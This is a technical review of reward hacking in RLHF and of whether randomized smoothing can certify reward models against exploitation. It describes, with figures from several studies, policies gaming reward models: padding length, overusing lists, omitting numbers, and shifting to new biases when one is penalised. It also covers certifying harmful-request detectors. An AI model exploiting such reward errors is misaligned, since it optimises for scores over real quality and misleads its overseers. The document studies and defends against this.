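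Researchers were still documenting such biases in late 2026. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length, and *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for biases toward authority, assertiveness and sentiment, among others.

A policy does not necessarily exploit a bias in its reward model. In the five models that Fein and colleagues tested, the correlation between reward and length among 64 answers to the same prompt averaged only 0.10 in absolute value, so most of the ranking depended on other factors. But training can amplify a weak preference. When Fu and colleagues trained a policy on raw scores, its average response more than doubled in length while its win rate collapsed. They also tried ODIN, which trains one reward head to capture length and another to measure quality, then uses only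 the quality head. Responses grew to four times their original length and won no comparisons. Bounding the reward prevented this failure, so part of it may come from unstable PPO training rather than length bias.

### Errors that separately trained reward models share

Older evidence comes from ensembles, which average the scores of several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built ensembles of five models in two ways. In the version that needed less compute, all five started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In the other, each had its own pretraining run.

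Both ensembles helped. When the largest models selected the best of several summaries, the selected summary beat the original policy's output 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the cheaper ensemble and 90% with the more diverse one. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies trained on the diverse ensembles had learned exploits that every member rewarded. On a dataset of requests for help, lists made up about 8% of the responses in the preference data, but about half of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids getting them wrong.

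Their explanation is that disagreement among an ensemble's members is informative near the training data, but a policy can move far from those data, to responses where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction and their agreement looks like certainty.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues later formalized this result. Suppose a developer draws n reward models independently from the same training process, averages their scores and finds the best policy for that average under a KL penalty. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the process's mean reward model, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. The policy therefore converges to the ideal one if the mean model is correct, but if the mean model scores lists too highly, the policy will overuse them however many models the developer adds. The theorem assumes bounded scores and perfect optimization,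 and the paper reports no ensemble experiments.

The same reasoning applies to noise in the input. Taking more draws makes the estimate of the smoothed reward more accurate without bringing the smoothed reward itself closer to the truth.

Agreement between models does not by itself prove that an error is broad, because many adversarial images, which are narrow errors, fool several separately trained classifiers. The form of the exploits is better evidence. A list is still a list after one word changes, and a summary twice the usual length is still far too long after losing a sentence. Small random changes will rarely move such a response out of the region that the reward models overrate.

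### Removing errors from the reward head

Liu and colleagues propose an editing method, HARVE, that targets broad errors directly. They first built 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one that contains a specific flaw. For the legal and policy questions, a language model rewrote lawyers' answers to introduce the flaw while keeping length and structure nearly the same. One flaw was the removal of appropriate caveats, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the careful original in only 21% of those pairs.

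For each reward model, HARVE targets the three or four professional flaws that the model handles worst. The method takes the training pairs that fooled the model, computes the average difference between the features of the hacked and good responses, and scales it to length one. These directions span a subspace. With P for the projection onto that subspace, HARVE replaces the final layer's weights w with

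w − αPw

At α = 1, the score no longer depends on the hacking directions. The chosen values ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edits reversed the sign of those directions' effect on the score.

On held-out pairs with the targeted flaws, the share in which the good response scored higher rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points. Fine-tuning the reward model on the same examples raised it by about 7 points. Accuracy on the other flaws rose for five models and fell by up to 2 points for three, although the paper's text describes an improvement for all eight. On the RM-Bench Hard split, seven models improved by 1 to 21 points, but Liu and colleagues had chosen α partly by looking at that benchmark.

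The success of a linear edit against reward hacking is weak evidence about how widely the error extends through the space of texts, and so about whether averaging can remove it. Every score is linear in the last-layer features, including the score of a narrow adversarial example. However, a direction computed from some responses also corrected the scores of others, which suggests that the error is broad, because many different responses must share it for that to work.

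The hacking directions also reflected more than a preference for length or polish. Removing only a general style direction, estimated by comparing long and short responses, lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points. Removing only the part of the hacking directions that remained after the style direction was taken out raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the full hacking directions raised it by 16.7. The errors are thus harder to name than "too long" or "too confident", though they still recur across responses.

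Liu and colleagues did not test HARVE by training a policy on an edited reward model. The professional hacked responses came from a language model instructed to write them, and an optimizer might find different errors from the ones people think to ask for.

### If narrow and broad errors coexist

Some known errors look narrow. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that leading reward models can score meaningless text above good answers. Random strings score poorly, so the high-scoring ones must be rare among meaningless texts, as one would expect if the errors were narrow. But a rare error could still cover a region of text that is wide compared with the noise, and the only way to find out is to score the neighbors of such strings.

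Defenders of smoothing can reply that reward models have both kinds of error, so removing one kind still helps. Ensembles are a good precedent, because they improved policies without removing shared errors. The sharpness correlations in image generation also suggest that some errors are narrow. Smoothing could handle the errors that nobody can describe in advance, while developers correct recognizable biases by other means. Ono and colleagues expect even verbose or template-like exploits to lie in sharp directions of the feature space, where a small change to the reward model would expose them. In their language experiments, however, the feature geometry contributed much less than the size of the advantage.

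The reply holds only if a policy that loses one exploit turns to real improvements rather than to the next exploit. Suppose a narrow error adds 3 points of reward, a broad one 2.5 and the best real improvement 2. Removing the narrow error moves the policy to the broad one, and true quality may not rise at all. If the broad error added only 1.5 points, removing the narrow one would leave the real improvement as the best option.

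*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift of this kind. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with and without a length penalty, using four random seeds for each setting. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training. A length penalty is a much cruder tool than smoothing, and nobody has shown that smoothing has the same effect. But the experiment does show that a developer can't count removing an error as a gain until a policy has been trained on the repaired reward.

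### Measuring what averaging removes

The dispute comes down to a quantity that researchers could measure during training: how much of a hacked response's excess score disappears under averaging. Take a response y that the policy produced and that a gold model rates poorly for its proxy score. Find another response y′ to the same prompt with the same gold score but a lower base reward. The two deserve equal scores, so the whole difference in base reward is excess. With r for the base reward and s for the smoothed reward, the share that averaging removes is

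1 − [s(y) − s(y′)] / [r(y) − r(y′)]

In ten dimensions with σ = 0.2, and with y′ well away from the error, this share is nearly 1 for a peak of width 0.1 and about 0.18 for a peak of width 1. For a linear preference it is 0.

Smoothing may shrink all gaps simply by compressing the scale. To control for this, researchers should compute the same share for pairs in which one response really is better and the base reward has the gap about right. Sampling error is manageable, since 400 draws per response give the smoothed gap a standard error of 0.07 if the noisy scores of each response have a standard deviation of 1 point.

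Researchers have to take the measurement on the policy's own responses as training changes them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish removing a bias from moving the optimization pressure onto another one, even if the true reward of every test response is known. The policy's own responses can be used to tell these apart if researchers also track traits such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. To test smoothing, they would repeat the measurement at regular intervals in two runs, one trained on the base reward and one on the smoothed reward. A high share throughout the first run would favor the view that policies exploit narrow errors, and a share near zero would favor the sceptics. If the share starts high in the second run and then falls while the gold score stalls, the policy has moved from narrow errors to broad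 ones.

The choice of gold model matters too, since a gold model that shares the reward model's bias toward lists would not count the extra lists as errors. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this when an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models detected less hacking than a separate language model not trained on those data.

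## Whether distance between texts can carry a certificate

A certified radius is useful only if inputs within it should receive similar scores. This is usually true of photographs that differ only by small changes to their pixels. Text has no equally natural measure of distance, so researchers have devised several kinds of noise for it. The choice of noise determines which distance the certificate uses.

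### Kinds of noise for text

| Noise | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| Replace random tokens with other tokens | A limited number of substituted tokens |
| Mask random tokens | A limited number of substituted tokens |
| Delete random tokens | A limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions |
| Swap random words for synonyms | Substitutions from a fixed list of synonyms |
| Add Gaussian noise to embeddings | Movements of the embeddings up to a Euclidean distance |

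Replacement and masking lead to certificates in Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Deletion leads to certificates in edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The two distances can differ greatly, because adding a word at the start of a text is a single edit but shifts every later word by one position.

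Synonym certificates come closest to covering only changes that preserve meaning. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* that these certificates assume the defender knows the possible substitutions in advance. A policy in training is not limited to a known set of substitutions.

*Text-CRS* (2023) adds noise to embedding vectors and permutes them. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptDel* that the resulting certificates typically do not cover even one edit to the text.

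### Deriving the masking certificate

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved a certificate for images with most of their pixels hidden. The same proof works for text. Suppose a reward model gives scores between 0 and 1, and a response x has L tokens. A noisy copy of x keeps the tokens at k randomly chosen positions visible and masks the rest, while the prompt stays visible. The smoothed reward s(x) is the average score over all choices of k positions.

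Now take a response x′ of the same length that differs from x in r positions, and apply the same choice of visible positions to both. If none of the changed positions is visible, the two masked texts are identical and get the same score. If at least one is visible, the scores can differ by at most 1. The averages therefore differ by at most the probability that a changed token is visible:

|s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ Δ

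Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(L, k) possible choices of visible positions, and C(L − r, k) of them avoid every changed position, so

Δ = 1 − C(L − r, k) / C(L, k)

If each noisy copy of a 200-token response has 20 visible tokens, one changed token is visible in a tenth of the copies, so Δ = 0.10. A smoothed score of 0.6 must then stay between 0.5 and 0.7. With five changed tokens, Δ is 0.41, and the score could be anywhere from 0.19 to 1.

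The table gives Δ for other numbers of visible tokens. Its last column covers a vote between two responses when only one of them changes. Even a unanimous vote is safe only while Δ is below one half, which limits the certified radius no matter how good the reward model is.

| Visible tokens out of 200 | Δ, 1 change | Δ, 5 changes | Δ, 10 changes | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0 |
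| 50 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 13 |

A longer response does not by itself raise the limit on certified changes. With a tenth of the tokens visible, the limit is still six changes for a response of 2,000 tokens. Showing only 20 of the 2,000 tokens would raise it to 67, but the reward model would have to score a long answer from 1% of its text.

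Masking protects best against exploits that depend on a short string. Suppose a reward model gives extra credit for a particular three-token phrase. If each noisy copy shows only 20 of 200 tokens, the whole phrase appears in fewer than one copy in a thousand, so the bonus almost disappears. But if a single word earns the bonus, the policy can repeat it 20 times, and at least one occurrence will be visible in 89% of the copies.

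### Why deletion covers insertions

Random deletion can certify robustness to changes in length because texts of different lengths can shrink to the same fragments. Suppose the noise deletes each word independently with probability 0.9, and a response wins 99% of the votes across its noisy copies. If someone adds six words, all six vanish from 53% of the copies, and what remains is distributed exactly like the noisy copies of the original. The response therefore wins at least 52% of the votes, but a seventh added word would lower this bound to 47%, which no longer guarantees a majority.

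Removing words is less dangerous than adding them. When the noise happens to delete the same words from the original, the resulting copies look like noisy copies of the shortened text. In this example, the certificate covers the removal of up to 37 words but the addition of only six, so it protects less against a policy that pads its answers.

### Certified radii for language models

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* certified a safety detector, built on GPT-4o, that flags harmful requests. On 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens with random replacement and 2.00 with masking. The researchers also marked the smallest set of tokens whose removal would make each request harmless. They estimate that an average request is sure to stay harmful through 2.12 token changes. The certified radius is therefore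 nearly as large as the requests' meaning allows, though both are only about two tokens.

Even this radius depends on a very low threshold. The detector flags a request if the smoothed probability of harm is at least 0.0046%. The noise masks each token with a probability of 10%, so it masks four changed tokens at once with a probability of 0.01%, which is above the threshold, and five with a probability of 0.001%, which is below it. No masking certificate in this setup can therefore exceed four tokens. When the researchers raised the threshold to 10% or 50%, the average radius fell to zero. A low threshold makes sense for a detector that should rarely miss a harmful request, but a vote between two responses needs a threshold of 50%.

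The gap between the certified radius and the number of harmless changes also grows as requests get longer. When each request was repeated five times, the estimated number of harmless changes rose to 14.60, while the best average radius for a detector built on Llama-3-8B was 6.84. The paper attributes most of this gap to noise that treats all tokens alike and therefore often hides the ones that matter.

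Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, combined masking with synonyms. Using ChatGPT-3.5, they report average radii of 1.58 words for the sentiment of film reviews, 3.51 for the topic of news articles and 1.16 for math word problems. These figures need three qualifications:

- They apply to a shortened text, in which a language model has kept only the words it considers most important. Changing the original text could change which words it keeps.
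- The proof assumes that changing a hidden word has no effect on the noisy copy. But a synonym lookup starts from the hidden word, so a different word can lead to a different replacement.
- The formula multiplies Δ by a constant that the strict proof sets to 1, and Wang and colleagues replace it with the smoothed probability of the predicted answer.

The last of these also affects an earlier masking method, RanMASK. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK's median radius on news topics rose from one word with 40% of the words masked to five with 90% masked. The approximation, which uses the smaller constant, is valid if the visibility of the changed words is unrelated to the model's answer. But an attacker would choose the words on which the answer depends, and a policy might too. With 20 of 200 tokens visible and a smoothed probability of 0.9, the strict proof certifies four changes and the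 approximation certifies five.

Deletion gives the largest radii. Huang and colleagues raise the deletion rate for longer texts, so that the model always sees a similar number of words. A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes the rate separately for each range of lengths. The table gives average radii in words, counting misclassified texts as zero.

| Task | Average length | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
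| Star ratings of reviews | 134 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 231 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| Detecting unreliable news | 270 | 5.65 | 10.69 |
| Detecting spam | 228 | 6.25 | 12.35 |

The best result, for spam detection, covers changes to about 5% of the words. Spam probably has telltale words throughout the message, so a few surviving words are enough to identify it. Predicting a star rating is closer to what a reward model does, but the average radius for that task is below one word.

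Search engines are another close comparison, since they also score texts to rank them. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) certifies that changing a limited number of words cannot lift a document into the top results. It compares each pair of documents by a vote over masked copies. The paper reports certificates for more than 20% of the top ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of the text. Under the bound derived above, a radius that large would require masking all but one word in each copy, so the method presumably relies on a less conservative estimate.

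### Noise that produces invalid text

Masked or scrambled text is unlike anything a reward model saw in training. But Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) showed in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that discarding the noisy copies that make no sense and averaging the scores of the rest can invalidate the certificate.

Suppose a filter discards nine noisy copies in ten, and one label wins 90% of the votes among the survivors. Only 9% of all the copies both survive and favor that label. The standard proof limits how fast this 9% can change as the input moves, but not how fast the share among survivors can change, because the survival rate can change too. In one example with Gaussian noise, the usual formula certifies a radius of 0.19 although the decision flips at a distance of 0.10.

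The solution is to count the discarded copies. Suppose the filter keeps half of the masked copies of a 200-token response, with 20 tokens visible in each, and the response wins 90% of their votes. Treating 90% as the smoothed probability would certify four changed tokens. Counting every copy gives 45% for the response, 5% against it and 50% discarded. The response is guaranteed to stay ahead only while 0.45 − Δ exceeds 0.05 + Δ, which allows two changed tokens.

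Repairing noisy copies is safer than discarding them. If two masked texts are identical, any repair that uses only the visible words treats them the same way, so the original certificate still holds. Khilji and colleagues prove the corresponding result for Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues repair masked text by asking the language model to fill in the gaps before it judges the completed text. When too few words remain to reconstruct the meaning, they remove the masks instead.

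CluCERT instead groups the noisy copies by meaning and discards all but the largest group. Which copies it keeps depends on the original input, and Khilji and colleagues say this case needs a separate analysis.

If a response contains a crucial error and the noise hides it, a language model repairing the text may well fill the gap with the correct word. The smoothed reward would then partly measure the quality of the repair. Repairing the text also doesn't change the distance that the certificate uses, which is still the number of tokens changed.

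### How far a policy's responses move

The edit distance between two texts is at least the difference in their lengths. The policy that Fu and colleagues trained on raw scores would tend to double the length of a 200-word answer. That takes at least 200 insertions, about 16 times the largest average radius in the AdaptDel experiments. Even when two answers sampled separately for the same prompt have the same length, they usually differ in far more than a dozen words.

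A certificate around one of the reference model's responses therefore gives no guarantee for most of the responses that a trained policy produces. One could certify the new responses too, but each certificate would cover only a small neighborhood, and the response at its center might already be an exploit. Another approach is to compare the two models' distributions over responses rather than individual texts.

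### When distance and meaning disagree

A certificate can also guarantee similar rewards for texts within its radius that deserve very different ones. Replacing "now" with "not" in "You should now stop taking the drug" reverses the advice. If each noisy copy shows only 20 of a response's 200 tokens, the smoothed rewards of the two versions can differ by at most 0.10. If their true scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the smoothed reward must be wrong by at least 0.35 on one of them. Improving the base reward model can't prevent this, because the changed word is hidden in 90% of the noisy copies.

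The math word problems in CluCERT show the same conflict. A radius of one word means the model's answer stays the same whichever single word changes. But if that word is a number, the correct answer usually changes. When it does, a valid certificate for a correct answer to the original problem would prove that the model gets the altered problem wrong.

Conversely, a paraphrase of a 200-word response may change most of its words and still deserve the same score, yet it lies far outside any of the certified radii above. A reward model could therefore score one wording much higher than the other without violating a certificate, and a policy could exploit the difference.

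*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* gives an extreme example of a detector that is stable because it ignores part of the request. In one experiment, the noise affects only the tokens after the first ten. If it hides all of those later tokens, the certified radius for them is infinite, because nothing there can affect the decision. The paper warns that such a radius can mislead, since even a short addition may change what a request means. A reward model that scored only the opening of each response would be just as stable against changes to the rest.

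Counting changed pixels works better for images than counting changed words does for text. Levine and Feizi showed their classifier only 45 of the 784 pixels in each picture of a handwritten digit, and the median certificate covered changes to eight pixels. On ImageNet photographs it covered 16. A person would almost always see the same object after such a change, so the classifier's answer should stay the same. Changing eight words, however, can easily reverse the meaning of a paragraph. Pixel distance does have the same problem that word distance has with paraphrases, because shifting a picture slightly sideways changes many pixels but not what it shows.

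### Noise in a semantic space

Defenders of smoothing can reply that the noise should act on meaning instead of words. An encoder, a network that turns a whole response into a single vector, could place paraphrases close together and "now stop" far from "not stop". The developer would add Gaussian noise to this vector before the reward model scores it. The standard certificate would then cover every response whose vector lies within the radius, however different its wording.

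To provide such a space, the encoder has to represent the whole text rather than embed each word separately. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings, and inserting a single word shifts the position of every later word.

The objection to measuring distance with an encoder is that the encoder is also a learned model and makes errors. If it places a bad response close to a good one, the certificate guarantees that the bad response scores nearly as well. A policy optimized for high reward is likely to find such responses, so smoothing would have moved the weakness from the reward model to the encoder.

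Khilji and colleagues note that a certificate in a learned space applies to the original inputs only if there is a verified bound on how far the encoder can move them. For text, the bound would have to limit how far the vector can move when a given number of words change, so the certificate would still depend on a distance between texts.

An encoder may still make fewer exploitable errors than a reward model, since it can learn from far more text than the limited set of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Researchers could test this on responses from a policy that has overoptimized its reward. For each response, they would find others within the certified radius and compare the gold scores of the whole group. If the scores vary widely, that distance cannot support a useful certificate, whether it counts words or measures meaning.

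## What smoothing costs in accuracy and computation

The developer has to choose a noise level σ, whatever distance the certificate uses. More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes real differences between responses harder to detect. For a label that wins a share p of the noisy votes, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). Raising σ usually lowers p, because the model is less accurate on noisier inputs, and a lower p reduces the radius.

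Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Responses A and B lie on opposite sides, each 0.5 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5 their smoothed scores are 0.84 and 0.16, and with σ = 2 they are 0.60 and 0.40. The gap shrinks from 0.68 to 0.20, and measuring it with the same relative precision takes about 20 times as many draws. Both noise levels give the same certificate, which is that A scores higher than B as long as each response moves by less than 0.5, its true distance from the boundary. Extra noise helps only if the boundary is so far away that the number of draws limits the certified radius, or if the base model makes scattered errors nearby that have less effect on a wider average.

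### Certified accuracy on images

Most of the evidence on this trade-off comes from ImageNet, where researchers report the share of test images that a smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares two noise levels on the same classifier. At σ = 0.5, it classified 74.4% of images correctly and certified 52.4% at radius 1 and none at radius 2. Raising σ to 1 lowered accuracy to 56.0% and the share certified at radius 1 to 37.4%, but raised the share certified at radius 2 to 24.0%. No image could be certified at radius 2 with σ = 0.5 because 10,000 noise samples can certify a radius of at most about 3.2σ, which is 1.6 at that noise level.

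The best results have improved a great deal since 2019. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest published figures, which the table compares with those of Cohen and colleagues. Both sets of figures use the best noise level for each radius. A change of length 1 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or shift 1,000 values by 8 steps each on a scale of 255.

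| Radius | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Certified accuracy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The newer figures come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of four or five points. Smoothing still lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The 2025 classifier got 79% of them right at σ = 0.5 and 68% at σ = 1. For comparison, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) gives an accuracy of 88.6% without noise for a larger classifier of the same family.

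A reward model has less accuracy to lose. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of new labelers about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a loss of ten percentage points would halve their advantage over guessing.

### Making the base model tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any base model, but a model trained only on clean inputs will usually fail on noisy ones. The sets of noisy and ordinary images barely overlap. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show that without training on noise, a classifier's certified accuracy falls sharply on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. This weakens the claim that smoothing can protect an existing reward model without retraining.

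The simplest remedy is to add noise to the training inputs and keep their labels. For a reward model, this means adding noise to the embeddings of both responses in each comparison, so the developer needs the original comparisons. If the noise hides the detail that made a labeler prefer one response, the model can only learn to give the two similar scores or to rely on cruder features that survive the noise, such as length.

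Training a model on heavy noise can also lower its accuracy when it is smoothed with less noise. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), an ImageNet classifier trained at σ = 0.25 scored 77.4% when smoothed at σ = 0.25, while one trained at σ = 1 scored 67.8% at the same smoothing level. When smoothed at σ = 1, the first scored 50.2% and the second 57.2%.

Salman and colleagues added adversarial training to smoothing. At each step, their method searches for a small change to the input that most increases the smoothed classifier's loss, then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the changed input. In a comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 63% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 40% at radius 1. Each step takes several times as much computation as ordinary training because the search needs its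 own gradients, averaged over several noisy copies. For a reward model, the method is also appropriate only if the changed response deserves the same preference label as the original. If the allowed change is large enough to turn "now" into "not", the model would be trained to ignore the difference.

Denoising leaves the scorer unchanged and adds a network in front of it that tries to remove the noise. As with repairs to masked text, the certificate remains valid. This approach certified 62% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, using a diffusion model as the denoiser and a classifier that was not trained on noisy images. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised that to 68%.

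Denoisers make mistakes, however. After one denoising step, the image equals

original + σ · (actual noise − estimated noise)

with both noises measured in units of σ. More noise thus magnifies any error in the estimate, and the estimate itself also tends to get worse. The classifier then receives images that differ systematically from its training data. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for the noise that misleads the classifier most after denoising, and train the classifier on the results. This produced the 74% in the table.

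A denoiser for text would need to turn noisy embeddings back into usable inputs for the reward model. A denoiser trained on ordinary text would make unusual responses more ordinary, which might remove original ideas as well as gibberish exploits.

Developers could also vary the noise by input. Sun and colleagues found that the σ giving the largest radius differs widely between images, so they train a second smoothed model to choose it. The certificate holds as long as the chosen σ stays constant within the certified radius, and certification takes about 60% longer. After fine-tuning, this classifier scored 74.0% on ImageNet and certified 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2, where a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies nothing. Varying the noise creates a problem for rewards that it does not create for labels, because noise compresses score differences. Two responses scored at different noise levels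 are no longer on the same scale, and a policy could gain reward by writing responses that get a favorable σ.

### Noise in two million dimensions

A 500-token response with 4,096 numbers per token has about two million coordinates. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate produces a noise vector about 1,430σ long. With 100,000 draws, the certified radius is at most 3.8σ. The reward model therefore has to score a response with added noise nearly 400 times as long as the largest change the certificate can cover.

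Image classifiers work despite a similar imbalance. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 coordinates, so the noise is about 100 times as long as the largest possible radius. But neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, while the noise varies from pixel to pixel, so averaging a four-by-four block cuts the noise to a quarter and leaves a patch of sky unchanged. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures therefore tolerate a higher σ, which gives them larger radii.

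Text has less of this redundancy. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens whose embeddings all lie at distance D from one another. To certify against the replacement of one token, the radius has to reach D, so σ must be at least D/3.8. At that level, each wrong token has a 2.9% chance of being closer to the noisy embedding than the right one, and on average about 2,900 wrong tokens are closer. The reward model would have to infer every word from a context that is just as noisy. If σ is instead D/10, the right token is closest at least 97% of the time, but the radius cannot exceed 0.38D, which is too small to cover one replacement. Real embeddings are not evenly spaced, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest why Gaussian noise on embeddings has produced certificates that typically don't cover a single edit.

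The best-known proofs about high dimensions concern certificates in the ℓ∞ norm, which allow every coordinate to change by up to ε, rather than Euclidean certificates. The formula for the Euclidean radius does not contain the number of dimensions d. But changing every coordinate by ε produces a change of Euclidean length ε√d, so in the example a Euclidean radius of 3.8σ covers an ε of only 0.0027σ.

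Three papers from 2020 show that this is not just a weakness of Gaussian noise. They use the family of ℓp norms, in which p = 2 gives Euclidean distance and larger values of p put more weight on the largest changes. Kumar, Levine and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each coordinate. For p above 2, the largest radius it can certify shrinks at least as fast as

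1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, by Blum, Dick and colleagues, covers the same norms without assuming independence and proves that the noise on nearly every coordinate has to grow with the dimension to keep the radius fixed. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, by Yang, Duan and colleagues, derives a limit for methods that use only how often each label is predicted. This limit tightens with dimension only for ℓp norms with p above 2.

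These results do not imply that Euclidean certificates must get worse in high dimensions. The results also matter less for text, where an edit changes all the coordinates of a few tokens instead of changing every coordinate slightly. The practical limit for a language reward model is how much noise it can tolerate while still scoring text accurately.

### Rare but good responses

Smoothing reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2020) proves that smoothing can shrink the region in which a classifier returns a given class. The region of a compact class shrinks because noisy copies of its members land in the class around it. Suppose that a class fills a ball of radius 10 in 1,000 dimensions. The noise is about 32σ long, so once σ exceeds 0.32, most noisy copies of even the central point fall outside the ball, and the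 smoothed classifier never returns that class. The paper also proves that training on noisy inputs does not necessarily solve the problem.

For a reward model, the counterpart of a compact class is a good response whose neighbors are mostly bad, such as a correct proof or a working program. Suppose a correct solution depends on ten particular tokens, and the reward model gives it 1 if all ten are present and 0.2 otherwise. A vague answer scores 0.5 whichever of its tokens are missing. If the noise deletes each token with a probability of 10%, all ten survive in 35% of the copies, so the correct solution gets a smoothed reward of 0.48 and ranks below the vague answer.

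The shape of the reward does not distinguish a correct solution from a narrow exploit if both score high while similar responses score low. The case for smoothing assumes that small changes to a good response usually leave it good, and that the reward model's errors are confined to small regions. That is plausible for tone or clarity but much less so for mathematics and code, where one wrong symbol can spoil an answer. Smoothing can therefore lower the scores of correct answers, and average accuracy could hide this if such answers are rare in the test set. Developers would need to measure accuracy separately on correct but unusual answers and on tasks where small changes matter.

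### When the responses are close in quality

An image classifier usually has to separate objects that look quite different. A reward model has a harder task, which gets harder still as the policy improves. Early in training, the responses to a prompt may include both good answers and confused ones. Later, most are competent, and they may differ only in a single step or qualification. Noise can hide those details even when it leaves the overall topic and tone intact.

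The draws needed to detect a difference grow with the inverse square of its size. Suppose that the noisy scores of each response have a standard deviation of 1 point. To rank two responses correctly about 98% of the time, the developer needs roughly

8 / (gap)²

draws for each. A gap of 1 point takes eight draws and a gap of 0.1 takes 800. If smoothing also halves the smaller gap, the number rises to 3,200.

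If smoothing shrank all reward gaps by the same factor, the developer could compensate by lowering the KL coefficient β. For example, halving every gap has the same effect on the best attainable policy as doubling β, so halving β would cancel it. Noise that erases some distinctions between responses and preserves others does more lasting harm, because rescaling the reward can't restore the lost ones. If the remaining distinctions are mainly in length and format, the policy will learn from those.

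### Counting the scores

A run of 2,000 steps with 512 responses per step requires about a million scores, or about a billion at 1,000 draws per score. A reward model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 trillion operations to score a 500-token response. On a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a million scores take about six hours and a billion take about 5,700 hours, or eight months. With 100,000 draws per score, scoring would take 100 times longer.

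Certifying images takes a lot of computation for the same reason. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images with 100,000 draws each would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, based on the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues reported.

Using a smoothed model takes far less computation than certifying it. With 100 draws, Cohen and colleagues classified an image in 0.15 seconds and reached 65% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 67% they got with many more draws. However, the procedure abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% at 10,000 draws. This matters for reward models because a policy needs a score for every response.

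Training could in principle use a single draw per response. The score of one noisy copy equals the smoothed reward on average, and an advantage computed by subtracting the group's mean is a linear function of the scores. The average policy update is therefore the same for any number of draws, though individual updates vary more with fewer draws. A single draw is not enough for smoothing with medians, or for methods that divide advantages by the spread of scores within the group, since noise inflates that spread. Only certificates need the large sample, and a developer could certify only some responses. Certifying 1,000 responses with 10,000 draws each would take 10 million scores, ten times the ordinary scoring for the run.

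### Certifying with fewer draws

Certificates need not always take tens of thousands of draws. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, estimate the share of the ideal average radius that n draws preserve as

1 − 1.64 · z / √n

where z is 3.29 for a failure probability of 0.001. This gives 46% for 100 draws, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000.

Seferis and colleagues tested the formula on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They paired harmful requests with noisy copies of a picture, and a second language model judged whether each answer was harmful. Using 100 draws instead of 10,000 roughly halved the average certified radius and lowered certified accuracy by about 15%. Because the hardware could process many copies at once, certification took only 2.8 seconds with 100 draws and 38 seconds with 1,000, compared with 1.6 seconds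 for an ordinary answer. They added noise only to the picture and call the choice of noise for text an open problem.

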